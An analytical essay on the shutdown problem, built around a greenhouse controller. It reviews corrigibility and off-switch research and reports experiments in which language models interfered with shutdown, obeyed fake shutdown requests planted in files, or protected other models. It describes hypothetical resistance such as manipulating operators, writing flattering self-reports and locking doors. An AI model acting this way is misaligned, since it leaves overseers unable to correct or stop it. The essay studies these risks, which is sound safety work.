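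If informed controllers leave the grid alone, the gain may be too small, or they may be reluctant to interfere outside the greenhouse. Offering an equally valuable improvement inside the greenhouse, such as a better seal on a vent, would distinguish between these explanations. A controller that fixes the vent for a gain of 0.001 but won't secure the grid for the same gain is reluctant to use the outside path, whereas one that ignores both is indifferent to small gains.

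The experiment also needs different kinds of controller. One that learns only from yields would have difficulty detecting the grid's value. If weather and ordinary mistakes give yields a standard deviation of 0.02, it would need about 3,200 seasons with a secure grid and 3,200 without one before a difference of 0.001 reached two standard errors. The extra variation from outages would raise each number to about 5,200. A planner could instead calculate the gain from the outage figures. Comparing the two controllers would show whether a weak path is safe because it has little value or only because trial and error rarely detects it.

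The earlier calculations predict distinct results:

| Controller | If the path is ten times weaker | If the search is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximizer that knows the path and loses nothing by using it | Still uses it | Still uses it |
| Exact maximizer that loses 0.005 by using it | Stops once the gain is below 0.005 | No change, unless it finds a less costly method |
| Best of n plans, with ordinary plans spread evenly up to a ceiling | Needs about ten times as many candidates | Starts to use a path about ten times weaker |
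| Best of n plans, with normally distributed ordinary plans | Uses a weak path slightly less | Uses a weak path slightly more |
| Quantilizer with a fixed q | Stays within the limit of p/q | Stays within the limit of p/q |

The five strengths and five levels of effort make 25 combinations per kind of controller. Running each combination 300 times independently could show where interference with the grid becomes common. But even if a combination produced no interference in 300 runs, the 95% upper limit on its interference rate would be about 1%. Confirming a rate below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 runs without interference for each combination, and the result would apply only to the paths in the simulator.

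## Does a small outside stake make an agent accept shutdown?

An operator can manage a controller that interferes with the grid as long as the operator can switch it off. But in a shutdown, the controller loses the part of the harvest that it would have added. That loss is inside the greenhouse, so the controller can still have a reason to resist shutdown, even if it has only 0.001 to gain from the grid and therefore little reason to fight anyone over it.

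The *inside stake* is the domain utility that the controller expects to lose through a shutdown. The *outside means* are the ways it could prevent a shutdown by acting beyond the greenhouse, such as persuading the operator, hiring a lawyer or copying itself to another company's server. Weakening outside paths can limit these means but doesn't change the inside stake. The off-switch is also an outside path, because it connects the operator's decision to the yield, and a designer can't weaken it without breaking it. The designer can only weaken the links that lead to the operator, for example by giving the controller no way to send messages. The controller could also resist without involving the outside world, for example by locking the greenhouse door or displaying healthy temperatures so that nobody comes to look.

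### What a shutdown takes from the controller

Suppose there is a 0.02 chance that the operator will stop the controller this season, and that growing the crop by hand would then reduce the yield by 0.05. The stake is the expected loss from shutdown, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, which equals the value of a secure grid. An exact maximizer will resist shutdown if it can do so reliably while reducing the yield by less than 0.001. Writing a flattering report on its own performance might reduce the yield by far less.

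That figure applies only until the operator decides whether to shut the controller down. Once the operator is walking towards the switch, the chance of a shutdown is close to 1 and the stake is 0.05, which is fifty times as large. A deterrent worth 0.002 to the controller would be enough to keep it from lobbying in spring, but too small to keep it from locking the door in July.

The stake also depends on the horizon and on what replaces the controller. The table gives the stake in seasons' worth of perfect yield, assuming a 0.02 chance of shutdown each season and a loss that continues to the end of the horizon.

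| After the shutdown | Loss per season | One season, before the decision | One season, after the decision | Twenty seasons, before the decision | Twenty seasons, after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The greenhouse stands empty | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 18 |
| The grower takes over by hand | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1 |
| A slightly worse controller takes over | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
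| An equally good controller takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A better controller takes over | −0.01 | −0.0002 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.2 |

If the grower takes over by hand after a shutdown, a horizon twenty times as long makes the controller's initial stake in avoiding shutdown about 186 times as large, because an early shutdown affects every later harvest. The stake is zero if the replacement is as good as the controller, or if the operator waits until after the harvest to shut down a one-season controller. If the replacement is better, the stake is negative and the controller has a reason to provoke a shutdown.

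The stake tends to be large when correction matters most. If the controller keeps its yield at 0.9 with a pesticide that poisons the river, and a lawful replacement would produce only 0.6, shutting the controller down would lower the yield by 0.3.

### Paying the agent to stop

An agent is *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentive to resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent has this incentive even if it knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

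They studied an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions. One applies when nobody presses the button, and the other rewards shutting down after a press. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will manipulate people into leaving the button alone. It does so whenever the extra chance of staying on, multiplied by the gap in utility between staying on and shutting down, exceeds the expected loss from the manipulation. The greenhouse calculation has the same form. If the reward is too high, the agent will try to make somebody press the button, perhaps by deliberately causing harm.

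The obvious remedy is to make the two outcomes equally good by crediting the controller with 0.899 whenever it shuts down. In a footnote, Soares and colleagues concede that nearly equal values may be enough while manipulation takes many resources, but that the values must be closer when it takes fewer. A small stake therefore does help, but how much depends on the resources manipulation takes. A credit of 0.889 leaves a gap of 0.01, which is harmless if preventing an otherwise certain shutdown uses at least 0.02 of the yield, but dangerous if a more capable controller finds a way that uses 0.005.

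This balance can also change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it much more to lose. Similarly, the controller would have more to lose from shutdown if a sunny spring raised the expected yield to 0.95, while a blight would make it prefer shutdown.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard with a finger on a detonator and an AI with no preference about whether the guard uses it. Soares and colleagues analysed a version of this idea that adjusts the credit as circumstances change. This version reduces the stake to zero, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. But it also won't give up anything to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. If it writes new software to run the irrigation, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make that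 software stop on command. The agent could then obey the operator while its irrigation program kept running. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this by representing the decision to obey separately from the shutdown of the system and any subagents.

Exact indifference also makes the agent choose its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Suppose the controller runs a wire from the outage alarm to its own off-switch. An outage now always triggers a shutdown, so every season without a shutdown is also one without an outage. The controller therefore calculates that the wire raises its expected yield from 0.899 to 0.9, and it would give up almost 0.001 of the yield to install it. But the wire prevents no outages, and it switches the controller off just when the crop needs the backup heater. Soares and colleagues call this behavior "managing the news".

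They also reject leaving the incentive in place while penalizing manipulation, because the agent would then search for forms of manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover. They think running such a search is already a mistake, even if the designer expects it to fail. That is a reason to want a stake of zero, but their own attempt to achieve one shows that a zero stake can create new problems.

### Agents that are unsure what people want

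In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for an agent with a positive reason to keep its off-switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the greenhouse controller is such a robot and is considering a new spray. It assigns a 90% probability to the spray being worth 0.05 to the grower and a 10% probability to it doing 0.2 of damage. Spraying at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.025. If the grower knows which case is real, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, because the grower will stop a harmful spray. The controller therefore gains 0.02 by leaving the switch alone.

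If the grower sometimes judges wrongly, in either direction, waiting is still better as long as the error rate is below about 31%. If the controller puts the chance of damage at only 1%, that limit falls to about 4%. If the controller has no doubt, it will bypass a grower who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

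A controller that cares only about yield has no such doubt. By its own standard, an operator who stops it makes a mistake that loses 0.05. If the chance of that is 0.02, its incentive to leave the switch alone is −0.001, which is the earlier stake with a minus sign. In the original game, disabling the switch doesn't reduce the robot's payoff, so even this small incentive is enough to make the controller disable it. If disabling the switch reduces the payoff by more than 0.001, the controller leaves it alone, so here too, the smaller the stake, the smaller the penalty needed to deter it. But a fixed goal of maximum yield removes the uncertainty that makes the robot in the game defer willingly. A designer could restore some of that uncertainty by leaving the controller unsure whether the grower wants heavy tomatoes or sweet ones.

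An agent can be uncertain about how to achieve its goal and still resist being stopped. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximize people's inner satisfaction and learn what produces it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defends a more hopeful view with the example of a dog that drops something disgusting when told to, even though it would rather eat it. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about people will take it seriously. This argument is reasonable for agents with broad concerns, but a controller that cares only about tomatoes will take the request seriously only if the operator seems to know something about the crop.

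### Patience, and lives of different length

Thornley (2024) proved in *The shutdown problem* that, under some conditions that seem weak, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press whenever it loses nothing by trying. Even a slight preference is enough, so in that case only a stake of zero is safe.

When resisting shutdown takes resources, an agent's willingness to resist depends partly on its patience. A research agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will give up more. Designers could make agents less patient, but Thornley points out that this also makes them less useful. The key question is then whether people can ensure that manipulation always takes more resources than the agent is willing to give up.

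A nearly local goal makes this easier, because the controller needs only enough patience to wait for one harvest. If the grower is ready to take over by hand, the controller will give up at most 0.05 of a season's yield to avoid a shutdown, compared with a full season's yield if it counts twenty seasons. This limit also helps with training the controller to be averse to resisting. Thornley worries that such an aversion might be too weak when an agent finds an unprecedented opportunity, but here any aversion that outweighs 0.05 would be strong enough. It might still be too narrow, because an agent trained not to block its button may learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of.

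In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents for which the size of the stake doesn't matter. Such an agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. This lack of preference can persist when one option is improved, whereas under ordinary indifference the smallest improvement to an option makes the agent prefer it. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

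Thornley gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short life with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of a long life with 3. Resisting uses up one paperclip and reverses the odds, so the agent has a 10% chance of a short life with none and a 90% chance of a long life with 2. An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent only compares lives of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it allows shutdown.

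Such a controller wouldn't give up a single tomato to avoid a shutdown, even if the shutdown would ruin the crop. The guarantee holds only if resisting uses up something, however little. It fails when the agent blocks shutdown by doing something that already serves its goal, such as building a factory on top of the button because the site is the most convenient. It can also fail if the agent would treat surviving after it resists as evidence that it is powerful and can achieve more. Thornley considers these cases rare and manageable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a similarly strict standard: blocking a requested shutdown must always be worse than some other option.

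Thorstad objects that such agents lose too much performance. In a small grid world where agents collect coins, they choose at random between short and long games, even when the long game offers far more coins. A greenhouse controller of this kind wouldn't spend any of its budget on protecting its own computer from overheating, so the grower would have to do that. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents towards this neutrality with a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length. According to Thornley, the method worked well in that setting. A follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extends the work to language models.

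### Shutdown experiments with language models

Language models have resisted shutdown even during trivial tasks. Thorstad recounts a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, in which some leading models usually interfered with a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a short set of math problems. A clear instruction to allow shutdown almost ended this interference in two of the most capable models but only reduced it in a third, Grok 4. Thorstad notes that this was a single study of one harmless task. But the task's harmlessness makes the result interesting for nearly local goals. Interrupting a short task takes away much of what the model was asked to achieve, so its inside stake can be large even when people wouldn't care about the loss.

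Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a competing explanation, that the models had two conflicting instructions and didn't know which took priority. When the researchers made clear that shutdown did, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, even when told it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in that setting. All three models also complied whenever the request came after they had submitted their answers. Either a stake of zero or the absence of conflicting instructions would explain that result.

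A commenter objected that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is reasoning as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that clearer instructions suppress only one example of such reasoning. Another replied that this shows a model protecting one assigned task, not a general tendency to preserve itself. The narrower motive is enough to cause trouble in the greenhouse, because a controller with no survival instinct could still lock the door before the harvest to finish its task.

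*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of software work. The models could check whether a request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8%, 1.4% or 3.6% of the time, depending on the type of work. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

The models complied most often when told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. That fits the idea of an inside stake, because a model has nothing to lose by stopping a cancelled task, but the requests also differed in wording and apparent authority. When models didn't comply, they often wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished, though such statements may not reveal the real cause. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request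 was genuine. Timing had no consistent effect. In one set of coding tasks, models generally resisted later requests more, while in the command-line tasks they resisted most about halfway through.

Most models complied less often when they had no way to check requests to stop. But outsiders can also exploit a model's readiness to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually complied with genuine requests, and it also obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones that Biyani and colleagues planted in files and other data. A controller with no stake in staying on might likewise shut down at a rival grower's request, unless it could tell who was asking.

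None of these experiments varied the size of the loss alone, so they can't show whether a model that resists over half a task would also resist over a thousandth of one. A model may also act to prevent losses other than its own. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. A controller that accepted its own shutdown might still hide a fault in a neighboring controller.
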